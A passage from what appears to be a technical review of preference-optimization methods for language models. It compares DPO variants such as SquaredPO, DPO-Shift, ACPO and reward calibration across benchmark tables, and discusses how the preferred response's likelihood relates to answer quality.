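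| Sharpness-aware training | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| SquaredPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| SquaredPO, four epochs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, win rate against the starting model, TL;DR | 34.7% | 51.0% |
| Reward calibration | Mistral-7B, average of six benchmarks | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Reward calibration | Qwen2.5-7B, average of six benchmarks | 44.8 | 45.3 |
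| ACPO | InternVL3-14B, POPE | 86.9 | 89.2 |

The largest gains from protecting the preferred answer's probability come from preventing the model from getting worse. After one epoch on TL;DR, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8%, slightly above SquaredPO's 50.8%. DPO's win rate then fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed at about 51%. SquaredPO therefore prevented a decline but never made the model much better than it had been before training. Pipano and colleagues point out that they used settings chosen for DPO. They also found that, under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch went on losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

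Reward calibration also helped most where DPO had failed. The uncalibrated Mistral-7B model scored 22.7 on ARC and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro, which is close to guessing. A second method, DDRO, had the same scores on both and on a third benchmark, so something had probably gone wrong in both runs. Oddly, the DPO model still did as well as the others on GSM8K. Calibration raised both models' averages to about 36, the level that SimPO and three other methods had already reached without it. For those methods, calibration changed the average by at most 0.15 points. It also helped Pythia-2.8B in open-ended writing, where the calibrated DPO model had a win rate of 70.6% against the uncalibrated one. For a method that already kept the two likelihoods apart, the win rate was 51.4%.

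Sharpness-aware training has produced modest gains most consistently, across three preference losses and several tests. But it adds a setting to tune, the size of the trial step. With a step of $10^{-4}$, the win rate against the chosen TL;DR summaries rose from 34.8% to 36.6%, but with $10^{-3}$ it fell to 29.9%. Flatter solutions often generalise better for other reasons, so these gains aren't clear evidence that protecting the chosen response helped.

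Luo and colleagues also repeated the test in which training to refuse had led to fewer refusals. They used Gemma-2B-IT with its own responses and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, sharpness-aware | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on the half of the pairs kept by CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
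| CHES filtering and sharpness-aware | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Filtering the data helped more than changing the optimiser, and combining the two worked best. DPO alone did far less damage here than in Razin and colleagues' run, where refusals on the training prompts fell to 54.8%. The test percentages are consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If so, DPO and no training differ by only one prompt.

ACPO's results come from models that answer questions about images. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the chosen reward peaked and then fell to about +2 under DPO, while ACPO held it near +10 with a slightly larger margin. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, DPO lowered the score from 88.5 to 86.9 and ACPO raised it to 89.2. DPO-Shift reached 89.0 with only about half of ACPO's gain in chosen reward. In the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO-Shift did no better than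 DPO, while ACPO still improved on the starting model. The training data are private, so others can't easily check these results.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, two language models judged answers from gated and ungated versions of four methods. The gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in all 32 comparisons. Every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so the results are weaker evidence than 32 independent comparisons would be.

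### When the chosen response is too likely

If a higher likelihood for the preferred answer were good in itself, the methods that protect it most should give the best answers. DPO-Shift makes this easy to test because a smaller $f$ protects that likelihood more. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, out of 10, on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
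| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

SFT alone scored lowest, and the strongest protection scored next lowest. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small $f$ makes the model overfit to the chosen answers and lose the benefit of contrasting them with the rejected ones. Near $f = 1$, the scores fluctuate by as much as the claimed improvements. Of the 16 settings tested, including some that changed $f$ during training, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen.

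Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity on the chosen responses in the test set, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It was 4.5 with $f = 0.95$ and 19.0 with DPO, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 22% and 5%. Yet neither model scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench with $f = 0.95$. DPO-Shift did beat DPO in a separate comparison, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and had to consider how close each response came to it, which favours a model that stays near the chosen responses.

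Shi and colleagues trained Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each method. Throughout training, they recorded the average log-likelihood of held-out chosen responses and used a reward model to estimate how often the trained model's answers would beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Answers didn't steadily improve as the chosen responses became more likely. A curve fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line. Very large margins between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses didn't reliably indicate better answers either, and in DPO and IPO runs they often came with a decline in answer quality after about 1,000 steps.

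Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower likelihood tended to produce more varied output and better answers to new prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest watching the model's ten most likely next tokens for two signs that the likelihood has fallen too far. The first is that their entropy starts to fall after rising, which suggests that other tokens are displacing those in the chosen responses. The second is that their combined probability falls, which makes random, out-of-place tokens more likely.

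These are correlations across training runs, and a single reward model judged the answers. But they agree with Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the run with the best test scores was the only one that made the chosen responses less likely. That drop was tiny, and larger drops may well hurt performance in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

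### Protecting one set of answers doesn't protect others

A steady likelihood for the chosen responses is also weak evidence about how the model has changed on prompts outside the preference data. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on tasks involving company filings, using DPO plus an SFT term and averaging log-likelihoods over tokens in the loss. The SFT term appeared to protect the chosen responses, which stayed about as likely as before. More than 96% of the growth in the margin between chosen and rejected responses came from the rejected ones becoming less likely.

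Yuan then tested three tasks that required exact formats, with 160 questions each, and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

| Task | In the preference data? | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in the right answer's log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | No | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | Yes | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Sorting a request into one of five categories | No | −30 | −1.47 |

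The sorting task was the worst affected in every run. Its answers are labels of a few tokens, while about two thirds of the preference pairs favoured a long analytical answer over a shorter one. Yuan suspects that this mismatch in format caused the damage but didn't measure its effect. Every run included the SFT term, so it's unclear whether the term reduced the damage or added to it.

Scoring can also be misleading. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 62% under exact matching, but 99% when Yuan counted equivalent forms such as "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

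Broader comparisons give little reason to expect that changing the loss will help much in general. In a 2026 study cited by Yuan, Li tested 20 variants of DPO and found none better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. In another 2026 study, Pollanen varied $\beta$ in a LLaMA model and found that larger margins went with much worse performance on logic tasks (correlation −0.91).
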